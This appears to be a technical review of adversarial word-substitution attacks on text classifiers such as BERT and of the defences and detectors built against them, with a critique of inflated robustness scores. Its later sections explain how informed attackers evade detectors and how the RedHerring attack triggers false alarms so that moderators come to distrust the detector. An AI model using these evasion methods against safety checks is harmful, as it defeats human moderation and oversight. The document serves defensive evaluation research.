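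The simpler procedure didn't work on the underconfident model, whose accuracy stayed at about 22%. Searching for the best temperature brought it back down to 17.8%. Raina and colleagues suggest this is because the right temperature lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. They also tried Platt scaling, a more flexible calibration method, but it was unreliable. It left DDi at an average of 38.8%, with a standard deviation of 32 points, and raised the underconfident model's apparent accuracy to 70.3%.

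They recommend the simpler procedure as a minimum for every robustness test. It is faster, and an attacker can run it with ordinary texts, whereas searching for the best temperature requires many similar queries, which a service might detect and block. Both procedures need the logits, or probabilities with enough decimal places to calculate them. If a service returns only "1.00", the attacker has to use a decision-based attack or try texts that fool a different model. Masking can therefore hinder a real attacker, but so can withholding the probabilities.

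Skipping calibration can also lead a developer to choose the worse model. With three search steps during training, DDi appeared to keep 61.1% under PWWS but kept 23.1% after calibration. With seven steps, the uncalibrated figure fell to 40.1%, while the calibrated figure rose to 31.2%.

### What high-temperature training really adds

Raina and colleagues also tested their own defence, which raises the temperature only during training, with and without calibrating the finished model. With a training temperature of 200, the film-review model's accuracy under TextFooler appeared to be 56.6%, but it was 26.8% after calibration. The same training at a temperature of 1 gave 18.8%. The real gain was 8 points, about a fifth of the apparent gain, and the higher temperature lowered clean accuracy by one point.

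The gain also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and between datasets. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, a temperature of 10 raised calibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 38.8% to 43.9%, but a temperature of 50 lowered it to 31.9%. On AG News, a temperature of 20 lowered it from 29.5% to 23.5%. With only about a tenth of the AG News training data, it rose from 32.3% to 38.3%, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

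They suggest that training at a high temperature helps because an attacker has to move the logits further to change the label. That can't be the whole explanation, because if a model's logits are simply ten times as large, each swap also moves them ten times as far.

These results strengthen the doubt about the highest scores in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*. In that 2025 benchmark, training DeBERTa at a temperature of 10 raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8% on the same film reviews (labelled MR). When Raina and colleagues used the same temperature and calibrated their models, accuracy under attack rose only from 18.8% to 23.2%. If the benchmark didn't calibrate its models, most of its 38-point gain probably comes from masking.

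### Voting instead of averaging

A defence can also hide the signal in the way it combines predictions. SAFER makes many copies of each incoming text, replaces words in them with random synonyms, and classifies every copy. RanMASK does the same but masks a random share of the words instead. Li and colleagues tested two ways of combining the predictions, using 100 copies of each AG News text. One method averages the copies' logits, while the other counts each copy's label as a vote and reports the share of votes as the probability.

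| Defence | Under TextFooler, averaging | Under TextFooler, voting |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% |

Each defence had the same clean accuracy with averaging as with voting. The undefended model was 19.1% accurate under TextFooler. Hiding 5% of the words barely changed that figure with averaging but seemed to more than triple it with voting.

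Suppose a swap lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.70 in every copy. The averaged logits change, but all 100 copies still vote for the same label, so the attacker sees a probability of 1 before and after the swap. Voting hides the change best when the copies are nearly identical. When 90% of the words are missing, the copies probably disagree more often and the share of votes gives the attacker more information, which would explain the smaller difference in the last row.

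Li and colleagues conclude that voting turns a score-based attack into a decision-based one, which is much harder to carry out. They caution that comparing voting with other defences may be unfair, and they recommend averaging when showing that a new defence works. Voting may still be useful in practice, but measuring its benefit requires a label-only attack such as HQA-Attack.

### Knowing the attacker's synonyms

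SAFER's score also depends on which synonyms it uses. Even with averaging, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6% when Li and colleagues gave it the attacker's synonym set instead of a different one. The same change raised DNE's accuracy from 28.7% to 44.9% and ASCC's from 28.2% to 39.0%. All three lost 0.5 to 0.9 points of accuracy on unattacked text.

These gains come from training on the same words that the attacker will use, not from masking. The models probably do resist those words better, but the higher figures hold only for an attacker who uses no others. The original tests of all three methods assumed such an attacker, and Li and colleagues recommend that future studies drop this assumption.

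### Attacks that are too weak

A test can also overstate robustness if the attack itself is weak. Li and colleagues' cap on queries barely restricts a greedy attack, which never returns to a word it has changed. On AG News, TextFooler averaged 419 queries per text against FreeLB++, far below the cap of 2,200 for an average text.

The cap does restrict attacks that revisit their choices. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues found that genetic and similar searches were slow and performed poorly within the limit, so they excluded them. With more queries, such searches can slightly outperform greedy ones, as Morris and colleagues had found with GeneticAttack. The published scores therefore measure robustness to attacks that stay within the query limit. A more informative test would report accuracy at several limits and show whether it was still falling at the highest.

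To save even more effort, some studies attack an undefended model once and test every defended model on the altered texts. Raina and colleagues show that this can overstate robustness. DDi's accuracy was 52.5% on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool the undefended model, but 18.4% under the calibrated attack, which searched for DDi's own weaknesses. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the altered texts often only just fool the model they were written for. Another model may classify them correctly without being any more robust.

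Raina and colleagues make a similar mistake when defending their own method. They report that the high-temperature model is 46.9% accurate on texts that TextFooler altered to fool an ordinary model, and conclude that this kind of attack can't undo its gains. But their direct attack on the high-temperature model had already cut its accuracy to 26.8%, so the result from a weaker attack adds no support for their method.

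Small samples make it hard to tell real gains from chance. If a model keeps a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen texts, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A score of 40% has a margin of error of about 3 points when measured on 1,000 texts and nearly 10 points when measured on 100. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* criticises testing on small subsets, but even a full test set can be small. MR has only 1,066 test reviews, so the margin is still about 3 points.

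Testing more texts also doesn't show how much a defence's results vary between training runs. In one configuration of DDi, accuracy under PWWS averaged 50.6% before calibration, with a standard deviation of 21 points. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* doesn't report this variation for its results.

Models are often tested against old attacks. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* notes that the TextAttack library contains only methods developed before 2021, and that another popular library, OpenAttack, stops at 2020. The benchmark's two attacks date from 2019 and 2018. Raina and colleagues also used TextAttack, so even their calibrated scores could fall further under a newer attack. Developers have had years to adapt their defences to these attacks, none of which uses a modern language model to rewrite the text.

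### Checking a claim of robustness

- Compare the defended model with an undefended one from the same study, and look at the loss of clean accuracy as well as the gain under attack.
- Look for calibration before any score-based attack. If the defence uses votes or hides its probabilities, look for a decision-based attack.
- Check that the attack queried the complete defended system. Texts written to fool another model are a much weaker test.
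- Find out whether the defender used the attacker's synonym set.
- See how many queries the attack could make, and whether accuracy was still falling when they ran out.
- Check the number of test texts and training runs. A gain of two or three points on 1,000 texts may be chance.
- Look at the dates of the attacks, and whether the testers designed any of them for this particular defence.
- Check the limits on meaning too, since loose similarity thresholds can make a model look more fragile than it is.

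## How do detectors work, and what do their scores mean?

Detection leaves the classifier unchanged. The detector gives each text a suspicion score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

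Published detectors look for quite different traces of an attack. In all the tests below, the attacker tried to fool only the classifier, not the detector.

### Rare words

Attacks tend to insert rare words, so FGWS (frequency-guided word substitutions), which Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the rare words in an incoming text with their most frequent synonyms and checks how the classifier's output changes. If the rare words caused the label, replacing them should change the output.

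*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) gives an example. A small neural network correctly classified a news item about a security flaw in web browsers as science and technology, with a probability of 99.0%. After TextFooler changed "features" to "hallmarks", "research" to "investigation" and several other words, the network classified the item as world news, with a probability of 54.2%. FGWS then changed "hallmarks" back to "features" and "spoofing" to "spoof". These changes restored the correct label, with a probability of 61.5%, although most of TextFooler's substitutions remained.

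The defender has to decide how rare a word must be before FGWS replaces it. Mozes and colleagues tuned this setting on examples of the attack they were testing against, which a defender facing an unknown attack can't do.

### Votes over random synonyms

Wang and colleagues' own method, Randomized Substitution and Vote (RS&V), doesn't try to guess which words the attacker changed.

1. Set aside the most frequent 2% of words in the training vocabulary, because replacing them mostly does harm.
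2. Make 25 copies of the incoming text. In each, replace a random 60% of the words (80% for long film reviews) with synonyms from WordNet or counter-fitted word vectors.
3. Classify every copy and add up the logits.
4. If the label with the highest total differs from the label of the incoming text, flag the text and return the new label instead.

The idea is that an attack finds a combination of words that together mislead the classifier, and that randomly changing words breaks up the combination. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 news items by replacing 40% of the words with a meaningless "unknown" marker. The classifier still labelled over 90% of the clean items correctly, and now about half of the adversarial examples as well. Replacing words with synonyms worked better because it preserves more of the meaning.

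The copies don't have to be good English. One copy of the browser story warned of a flaw that "blue users at risk", but the vote still returned science and technology with a probability of 93.6%. SAFER and DNE also combine predictions on randomly altered copies, but RS&V then compares the combined prediction with the original one and raises an alarm if they disagree. It has no threshold that a defender could adjust to reduce false alarms.

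### Reactions to missing words

WDR (word-level differential reaction), which Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes words one at a time and examines the classifier's logits after each removal. Suppose an attack has left a negative review with logits of 1.2 for "positive" and 1.0 for "negative". Removing one of the substituted words might change them to 0.6 and 1.4, which changes the label back to "negative". In an ordinary positive review with logits of 4.0 and 0.5, several words probably support the label, and removing any one word makes little difference.

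GPS, by Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, applies a similar test to the model's internal representation of the text. It first ranks the words by the size of the loss gradient for each word's vector, much as A2T does. It then masks each of the top 20 words in turn and measures how far the vector for the whole text moves:

$$s_k = 1 - \cos(e, \tilde{e}_k)$$

Here $e$ is the vector of the full text, $\tilde{e}_k$ is its vector with word $k$ masked, and $s_k$ is zero if masking the word doesn't change the vector's direction. A small neural network takes the gradient scores and the values of $s_k$ in word order and classifies the text as adversarial or not. The network has to be trained on examples, and Tuck and Verma used 5,000 texts for each combination of dataset, attack and classifier, half of them adversarial.

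On average, $s_k$ was 0.028 for adversarial texts and 0.014 for clean ones. Tuck and Verma conclude that the attacker's words are unusually sensitive to masking. But when they masked random words instead, the averages were 0.026 and 0.013, almost the same ratio. The attack seems to make the whole text less stable, whichever words it changed.

Choosing which words to mask by gradient made the detector more accurate than choosing them at random, for example 84.5% against 71.7% on news items altered by BERT-Attack. But the random version also gave every chosen word the same importance score, so the detector lost the gradient information too. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from masking better words and how much came from the gradients themselves.

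*TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) relies on gradients alone. It calculates each word's influence on the prediction in four ways, feeds each set of scores to a separate small network, and combines the four outputs. If it flags a text, it replaces the most influential words with frequent synonyms and classifies the text again.

### Texts that fit their label badly

The methods above change a text or estimate the effect of changing it. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) introduces RDE (robust density estimation), which instead measures how closely a text resembles the training texts with the label the model gives it. RDE compares the texts' features, the 768 numbers that BERT computes for each text just before the final step that produces the logits. Training texts with the same label tend to cluster in this 768-dimensional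 space, and an adversarial example often falls outside the cluster for the label it receives.

RDE describes each cluster with a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. For label $k$, with centre $\mu_k$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, the density at a point $z$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\right).$$

The covariance matrix records how widely the cluster spreads in each direction, and the formula uses it to give the same distance more weight where the cluster is narrow. For example, a cluster might have two features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A distance of one unit from the centre in the first feature adds $(1/2)^2 = 0.25$ to the squared distance, while one unit in the second adds $(1/0.1)^2 = 100$.

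Directions in which the features vary little also magnify estimation errors. A covariance matrix for 768 features contains about 295,000 separate numbers, and Yoo and colleagues estimated the matrices from a sample of 8,000 training texts. Some directions had an estimated variance of around $10^{-12}$, and dividing by such a small number can turn a tiny error in the centre into a large error in the density.

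To deal with this, they first use kernel principal component analysis to reduce the 768 features to the 100 combinations that vary most, including curved patterns that the ordinary version would miss. They then use the minimum covariance determinant method to remove outliers. It searches for the subset of training texts, just over half of them by default, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant reflects the cluster's volume, so this selects the tightest group and keeps a few outliers from shifting the estimated centre.

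The classifier labels a new text, and RDE calculates the density of that label's cluster at the point where the text falls. If the density is low, RDE flags the text. Fitting the clusters takes about 25 seconds and needs only clean training texts. For short film reviews classified by RoBERTa, a plain Gaussian caught 44.2% of TextFooler's examples at a 10% false alarm rate. Kernel principal component analysis raised this to 63.2%, and removing outliers raised it to 74.1%.

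*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that clusters are Gaussian. Its detector, LAROUSSE, makes random straight cuts through the feature space and measures the share of training texts with the same label that fall on the new text's side of each cut. This share is substantial for most cuts if the new text is in the middle of the cluster, but often close to zero if it is an outlier.

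### How researchers build the tests

To test a detector, researchers need a mixture of clean and adversarial texts, and Yoo and colleagues describe two ways of making one. The tester can draw two groups of texts that don't overlap, attack one, and use the other as the clean texts. Alternatively, the tester can attack a single group and use the original versions of those same texts as the clean ones.

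When the clean and adversarial texts come from separate sets, the tester can choose the ratio between them. Yoo and colleagues aimed for roughly equal numbers in their main tests. If both come from the same set, the ratio depends on how often the attack works. For example, TFAdjusted, the strict version of TextFooler, fooled BERT on only 11% of the long film reviews it attacked, which left about nine clean texts for every adversarial example.

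The main tests of RDE, LAROUSSE and GPS all leave out failed attacks, where the altered text still gets the right label. Including them sharply lowered RDE's scores for TFAdjusted and BAE, two attacks that often fail. Some failed attempts are nearly identical to clean text, so missing them isn't much of a fault. A failed attack also doesn't reduce a classifier's accuracy, but a company that uses reviews to measure public opinion may want to exclude everything an attacker wrote. Failed attempts could also reveal an attacker, since TextFooler queried BERT an average of 558 times per long film review and only the last query of a successful attack changes the label.

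### What the detectors caught

Yoo and colleagues compared RDE with FGWS and with a detector based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The table shows the detection rates for BERT classifiers at a false alarm rate of 10%, using separate sets. Detection rate here has its usual meaning, the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags. The paper defines it as the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, but its other figures fit only the usual meaning. TFAdjusted produced too few examples on the short reviews to test.

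| Texts and detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews, perplexity | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 24.5% |
| Long film reviews, FGWS | 84.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Long film reviews, RDE | 96.6% | 87.8% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| News, perplexity | 75.7% | 70.8% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| News, FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 64.3% | 63.8% |
| News, RDE | 95.8% | 88.7% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
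| Short film reviews, perplexity | 31.7% | 29.2% | 22.2% | – |
| Short film reviews, FGWS | 60.8% | 79.9% | 34.7% | – |
| Short film reviews, RDE | 66.1% | 54.3% | 48.0% | – |

RDE had the best AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate, is the chance that a detector gives a random adversarial example a higher suspicion score than a random clean text, so guessing gives 50%. Because AUC covers every possible threshold, detectors with similar AUCs can have very different detection rates at the threshold a defender would use. For PWWS attacks on short reviews, FGWS had an AUC of 86.7% and RDE 86.6%, but at a 10% false alarm rate FGWS caught 79.9% of the attacks and RDE 54.3%.

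RDE's lead is still impressive because it was fitted without adversarial examples, while FGWS's rare-word threshold was tuned on each attack. All three detectors did much worse on the short reviews, which have a median length of 16 words.

Other researchers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are adversarial) and the detection rate. Wang and colleagues tested BERT on long film reviews under five attacks. RS&V had an average F1 of 96.5%, compared with 91.8% for FGWS and 79.6% for DISP, an older detector that trains a network to spot altered words.

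Shen and colleagues report an F1 of 89.9% to 97.5% for TextShield in twelve tests, better than WDR or FGWS in every one. But they copied the WDR and FGWS scores from earlier papers, so the detectors may have been tested on different texts. TextShield also did worse when another team tested it. On long film reviews altered by TextFooler, Shen and colleagues report an F1 of 96.6%, while Tuck and Verma measured an accuracy of 87.0% with one classifier and 75.6% with another. Tuck and Verma used different classifiers and rewrote TextShield from its description because they couldn't find the official code, so it isn't clear which figures are closer to the truth.

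Tuck and Verma claim a detection accuracy of over 85% for GPS. The average over their 18 tests was 88.5%, but five of the six tests with BERT-Attack came in below 85%. The lowest figure was 75.5%, for DeBERTa on long film reviews. Random guessing would score 50% on a balanced test set.

### Attacks or odd wording?

Readers' ratings have shown that word-substitution attacks often produce clumsy text, so a detector might be reacting to bad writing and miss an attacker who writes well. Testing detectors on TFAdjusted, an attack with stricter limits, partly checks for this.

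The perplexity detector fails this test. For long film reviews, its detection rate fell from 48.7% under TextFooler to 24.5% under TFAdjusted, and for news it fell from 75.7% to 32.8%. FGWS's detection rate also fell, by 12.0 and 18.6 points, because an attack with tighter limits has fewer opportunities to use rare words. Both detectors depend to some extent on the attack being crude.

RDE caught slightly more of TFAdjusted's examples than of TextFooler's, so odd wording can't be its main signal. The shared-set test also makes it unlikely that RDE caught TFAdjusted's examples only because the attack succeeds on reviews that were already unusual or ambiguous. In that test, about one in nine of the clean texts was the original of an adversarial example. If RDE had scored the altered reviews as no more anomalous than their originals, its AUC could have been at most about 94%. It was 98.6%, so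 the word swaps themselves must have moved the reviews to less usual parts of the feature space.

Attacked texts may not have moved far, since attacks usually stop once the label changes. For example, the classifier labelled the altered browser story world news with a probability of only 54.2%. Colombo and colleagues' results suggest that detectors rely heavily on this low confidence. They tested a Gaussian detector, apparently without RDE's two refinements, on all the features of BERT and then on the logits alone. The logits are only two numbers for a film review and four for a news item, but the average AUC was slightly higher with them, at 90.1% against 88.8%. The low confidence results from when current attacks stop, so an attacker who knows that a detector relies on it can keep changing the text after the label changes, until the classifier is more confident.

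Feature-space detectors test for unusual text, which may not be an attack. A film review in dialect, or a news item about a subject that didn't exist when the classifier was trained, may also fit its label's cluster badly. Evaluations of these detectors don't measure this problem, because they take their clean texts from the same datasets as the training texts. Even within one dataset, Colombo and colleagues found that the false alarm rate for two of the attacks on long film reviews varied by more than 30 points between random selections of clean texts.

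### Meeting a new attack

A detector that learns from adversarial examples may recognise only the kind in its training data. Tuck and Verma trained GPS on one attack and tested it on another, using long film reviews and Yelp reviews. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Trained on | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on DeepWordBug | Tested on BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.904 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
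| DeepWordBug | 0.875 | 0.943 | 0.649 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.875 | 0.862 | 0.844 |

A detector trained on DeepWordBug, which makes typos, had an F1 of 0.943 against more typos but only 0.649 against BERT-Attack. About a third of that fall comes from BERT-Attack being harder to detect, since even a detector trained on it reached only 0.844. The rest comes from training on a different attack. Flagging every text in a balanced test would give an F1 of 0.667, slightly higher than the typo-trained detector's score against BERT-Attack.

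Training on TextFooler worked nearly as well against BERT-Attack as training on BERT-Attack itself. Tuck and Verma think that learning from a weak attack doesn't prepare a detector for a strong one, but typos may also affect the model differently from word substitutions. When they compared ways of ranking words, the rankings that were better at finding the attacker's changes made GPS more accurate against BERT-Attack and TextFooler. There was no such connection for DeepWordBug, perhaps because its misspellings disturb the model's representation of a text so much that GPS can detect them without finding the misspelled words. A defender would do well to include word substitutions in the training examples.

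Changing the dataset mattered much less. A version of GPS trained on Yelp reviews scored 0.878 on long film reviews, compared with 0.883 on Yelp.

Shen and colleagues trained TextShield without the attack they would test it on. For the test on GA, a genetic algorithm, they trained it on TextFooler, PWWS and IGA. But IGA is an improved version of GA, so the training data still included an attack similar to the unseen one. Against two attacks that alter sentences more broadly, TextShield's F1 was between 76.9% and 81.4%.

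RDE and LAROUSSE don't learn from attacks, but how well they work still depends on the attack. In Colombo and colleagues' tests on short film reviews, catching 90% of the adversarial examples meant false alarm rates from under 10% to over 70%, depending on the attack.

### When attacks are rare

Most tests use about as many adversarial texts as clean ones. Few real services receive nearly that high a proportion of attacks, so a much larger share of a detector's alarms would be false in practice than in the tests.

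Suppose a service receives a million texts, and one in every 1,000 is adversarial. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of clean texts. It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 99,900 of the 999,000 clean texts, so fewer than 1% of its 100,800 alarms are actual attacks.

In general, if $r$ is the share of texts that are adversarial, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

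$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}.$$

The table applies this to the same detector.

| Adversarial share of incoming texts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test) | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

F1 depends on precision, so it also falls as attacks become rarer. Against TFAdjusted, RDE had an F1 of 95.0% with roughly equal numbers of clean and adversarial film reviews, and 73.7% in the shared-set test, which had about nine clean texts for each adversarial one. Its detection rate was 98.8% in both tests. In the example with one attack per 1,000 texts, the F1 would be under 2%. AUC isn't affected by the proportions, so it is a fairer way to compare detectors, but a detector with a high AUC can still have low precision when attacks are rare.

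A false alarm rate of 10% may be optimistic. Colombo and colleagues set their detectors to catch 90% of adversarial examples and averaged the results over nine attacks and three datasets. LAROUSSE, using the full set of features, had a false alarm rate of 32.1% for BERT and 29.0% for RoBERTa. The simpler Gaussian detector's rates were 49.7% and 44.1%. At a rate of 29.0%, the service in the example would get about 290,000 false alarms and 900 correct ones.

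For half of the alarms to be real, a detector that catches 90% of attacks would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%. Detection rates measured at a 10% false alarm rate don't show how many attacks the detector would still catch at that stricter setting. A test with 1,000 clean texts would produce only about one false alarm on average, which is too few to measure such a low rate accurately, but a million clean texts would be enough.

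How much harm false alarms do depends on what happens to the flagged texts. If a person has to read each one, 100,000 false alarms are probably unmanageable. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a company surveying public opinion could discard suspicious reviews, because it can do without some genuine ones. That works if the false alarms are spread evenly across groups of writers, but a detector that flags unusual texts could remove some groups' reviews more often than others' and so distort the survey.

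Repairing flagged texts makes false alarms less harmful, because a clean text usually keeps its correct label after the repair. For BERT on news items, RS&V raised accuracy on TextFooler's altered texts from 61.3% to 92.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 94.6%. If one text in 1,000 is adversarial, RS&V prevents about 31 errors on attacked texts and adds about 300 on clean ones per 100,000 texts. It reduces total errors only when more than about 1% of texts are adversarial. On long film reviews, RS&V raised clean accuracy by 0.2 points, so its only drawback there was the computation for 25 extra classifications per text.

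## Do detectors survive an attacker who knows of them?

The detection rates in the previous section come from attackers who tried to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector needs a single altered text that gets the wrong label and raises no alarm. If $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label, $s$ the detector's suspicion score and $t$ its threshold, the attacker looks for a text $x'$ that keeps the original meaning and satisfies

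$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad s(x') < t.$$

An attacker who must also stay below the detector's threshold can't use some of the texts that fool the classifier. How much this helps the defender depends on how many adversarial examples remain below the threshold and whether a search can find them. A detection rate on texts written without the detector in mind doesn't measure either.

### What happened with images

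Researchers first met this problem with image classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker didn't know there was a detector, the second knew how the defender had trained it but had no access to the trained detector, and the third knew everything about it.

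Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognise adversarial images. They caught 98.5% and 98% of the pictures of handwritten digits that the unaware attacker had altered. The fully informed attacker fooled both systems every time, and the average size of the change needed rose only from 2.05 with no detector to 2.26 against one and 2.31 against the other, an increase of 10% to 13%. For small colour photographs, the increase was under 5%.

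Of the ten detectors, five made the classifier no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner also found that the result depended on how the attacker combined fooling the classifier and evading the detector into one score to optimise. The most obvious way often failed, which made the detector look much stronger than it was. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated three years later had also looked strong because their adaptive tests were incomplete.

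These results may not carry over to text. Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts as pixels can, so an attacker may have fewer ways to evade a text detector.

### Attacking the classifier and detector together

Wang and colleagues compared two detectors on news items, using a small neural network as the classifier. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms, while RS&V, their own method, takes a vote over randomly reworded copies. They let five attacks query the whole system, including the detector. The table shows the share of texts that received the correct label after any repair. Among the attacks, PSO searches with a "swarm" of candidate texts, and HLA sees only labels.

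| Attack | No detector | FGWS, attacker unaware | FGWS, attacked jointly | RS&V, attacker unaware | RS&V, attacked jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| PSO | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 24.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLA | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

FGWS lost most of its benefit against informed attackers. For attacks other than TextFooler, it raised accuracy by 32 to 40 points when the attacker was unaware of it, but by only 5 to 9 when the attacker was informed. For TextFooler, the remaining gain is either 26 or 16 points, because the paper gives the undefended accuracy as both 24.8% and 34.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks got past FGWS by using only common words, which it doesn't change. This is plausible, but they didn't check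 the altered texts for it. FGWS also processes the same text the same way every time, which gives the attacker reliable feedback.

RS&V lost only about one point on average. Wang and colleagues "postulate" that RS&V's randomness makes it harder for the attacker to find effective changes. If so, the high score may partly reflect gradient masking.

RS&V draws new random copies for every query, so the same text gets a slightly different score each time. Suppose a swap lowers the probability of the correct label by 0.02 on average, and the random copies make each measurement vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker who compares one query before the swap with one after it will see a fall only about 61% of the time, so an attack that relies on single queries is largely guided by noise. Averaging 25 queries for each version raises this to 92% but requires 25 times as many queries.

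Wang and colleagues report no attack that averages over the random draws. The result for HLA is also a little odd, because accuracy was 1.3 points higher when the attacker knew about the detector. An informed attacker can always ignore that knowledge, so a good joint attack should do at least as well as an unaware one. The difference is small and could be chance, but it is no evidence that the attack used information about the detector.

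SAFER, which also relies on random synonyms, gives another reason to doubt RS&V's score of 85.0%. It kept only 46.6% accuracy on news items under TextFooler in Li and colleagues' most favourable test with averaged logits. It used 100 copies to RS&V's 25, which should roughly halve the noise. The classifiers and attack settings were different, so the gap doesn't prove that RS&V's score is inflated, but it makes the score too doubtful to rely on until someone has tried the averaged attack on RS&V.

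### Attackers who know how RDE works

RDE flags texts that fall outside the usual cluster for their label. Yoo and colleagues tested it against an attacker who knows this but can't see the model's parameters. After the label changes, this attacker keeps changing words until the classifier gives the wrong label a probability above 0.9, which should bring the text closer to that label's cluster. When TextFooler attacked a RoBERTa classifier this way, the average number of queries rose from 625 to 786.

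The table shows the AUC on long film reviews.

| Attack and classifier | RDE, ordinary attack | RDE, informed attack | RDE after fine-tuning, informed attack | FGWS, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 97.7% | 94.7% | 95.6% | 87.9% |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 98.6% | 92.9% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| PWWS, BERT | 95.2% | 92.4% | 94.2% | 92.2% |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 97.2% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 95.3% |

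With TextFooler and RoBERTa, the clean text looked more suspicious than the adversarial one in 7.1% of random pairs, up fivefold from 1.4%, though the falls in AUC look small. Yoo and colleagues give only the AUC for this test, so it isn't clear how many attacks RDE would still catch at a 10% false alarm rate.

FGWS and the perplexity detector did slightly better against the informed attacker than against the ordinary one, probably because the informed attacker had to change more words. A defender could therefore run one of them alongside RDE. But the informed attacker wasn't trying to avoid rare words, and the joint attacks on FGWS suggest that an attacker who knew about both detectors could do so.

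As a countermeasure, Yoo and colleagues fine-tune the classifier to be as uncertain as possible about adversarial examples that the defender has already caught. This pushes these texts away from the clusters and back towards the boundary between the labels. The fine-tuning took only 80 examples and five small updates, left clean accuracy almost unchanged, and recovered between 0.9 and 2.5 points of AUC. The examples came from the ordinary attack, so the defender didn't need examples of the informed one. Yoo and colleagues don't say whether the attacker could query the fine-tuned classifier and adapt again.

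The RDE paper acknowledges that an attacker with full access to the model could easily evade the detector by targeting its density score directly. The paper doesn't test that attack, but approximates it by requiring the classifier to give the wrong label a probability above 0.99. The resulting texts evaded RDE but had more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals, so the paper argues that human readers or other detectors would notice them. However, a classifier can be very confident about a text that is still far from the centre of that label's cluster of training texts. An attack that aims for high confidence may therefore change more words than evasion requires, and one that targets the density score might produce better writing.

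High-confidence attacks may also evade GPS, the 2026 detector that masks words and measures how far the text's vector moves. In their conference paper, Tuck and Verma test it on three fixed attacks and report no attack designed to evade it. They call the instability that GPS measures an intrinsic property of adversarial examples and link it to these texts lying near a decision boundary. If an attacker keeps editing a text after its label changes, the text moves away from that boundary, so the instability may shrink. Carlini and Wagner had already found that several properties once thought intrinsic to adversarial images disappeared when the attacker tried to remove them.

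### Setting off false alarms

An attacker can also make the detector useless without fooling the classifier. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) imagines a company's website where a classifier blocks some posts automatically, a detector checks those that pass, and a human moderator reads any that the detector flags. The attacker alters posts so that the detector flags them but the classifier still labels them correctly. The moderator keeps finding nothing to correct, so the company may eventually ignore the detector or switch it off.

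The attack adds words to a text to trigger the detector without changing the label. Rusert tested it on four datasets with three classifiers each. The detectors were FGWS; WDR, which measures how the logits change when words are removed; and UAPAD, which adds a fixed perturbation to the text's vectors and flags the text if the label changes. The averages below are calculated from the accuracies Rusert reports.

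| Detector | Unaltered texts flagged | Altered texts flagged | Change in classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 24.5% | 63.2% | +3.0 points |
| FGWS | 17.3% | 79.6% | +7.8 points |
| UAPAD | 23.4% | 62.4% | +7.7 points |

Classifier accuracy rose because the attack rejected any change that would cause a mistake and kept some that happened to correct a mistake. Short texts were the easiest to use. WDR flagged 95.2% of the altered one-sentence film reviews when protecting a RoBERTa classifier.

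Rusert counts these alarms as false because the classifier is still right, but that is debatable, since someone has tampered with the texts. Three annotators saw each text with the classifier's label and the detector's verdict. They agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, 67% of texts altered by PWWS and 87% of unaltered texts. That fits the idea that moderators would come to distrust the detector, but there were only 40 texts of each kind, the annotators often disagreed with one another, and the study didn't follow moderators over time to see whether they stopped responding to alarms.

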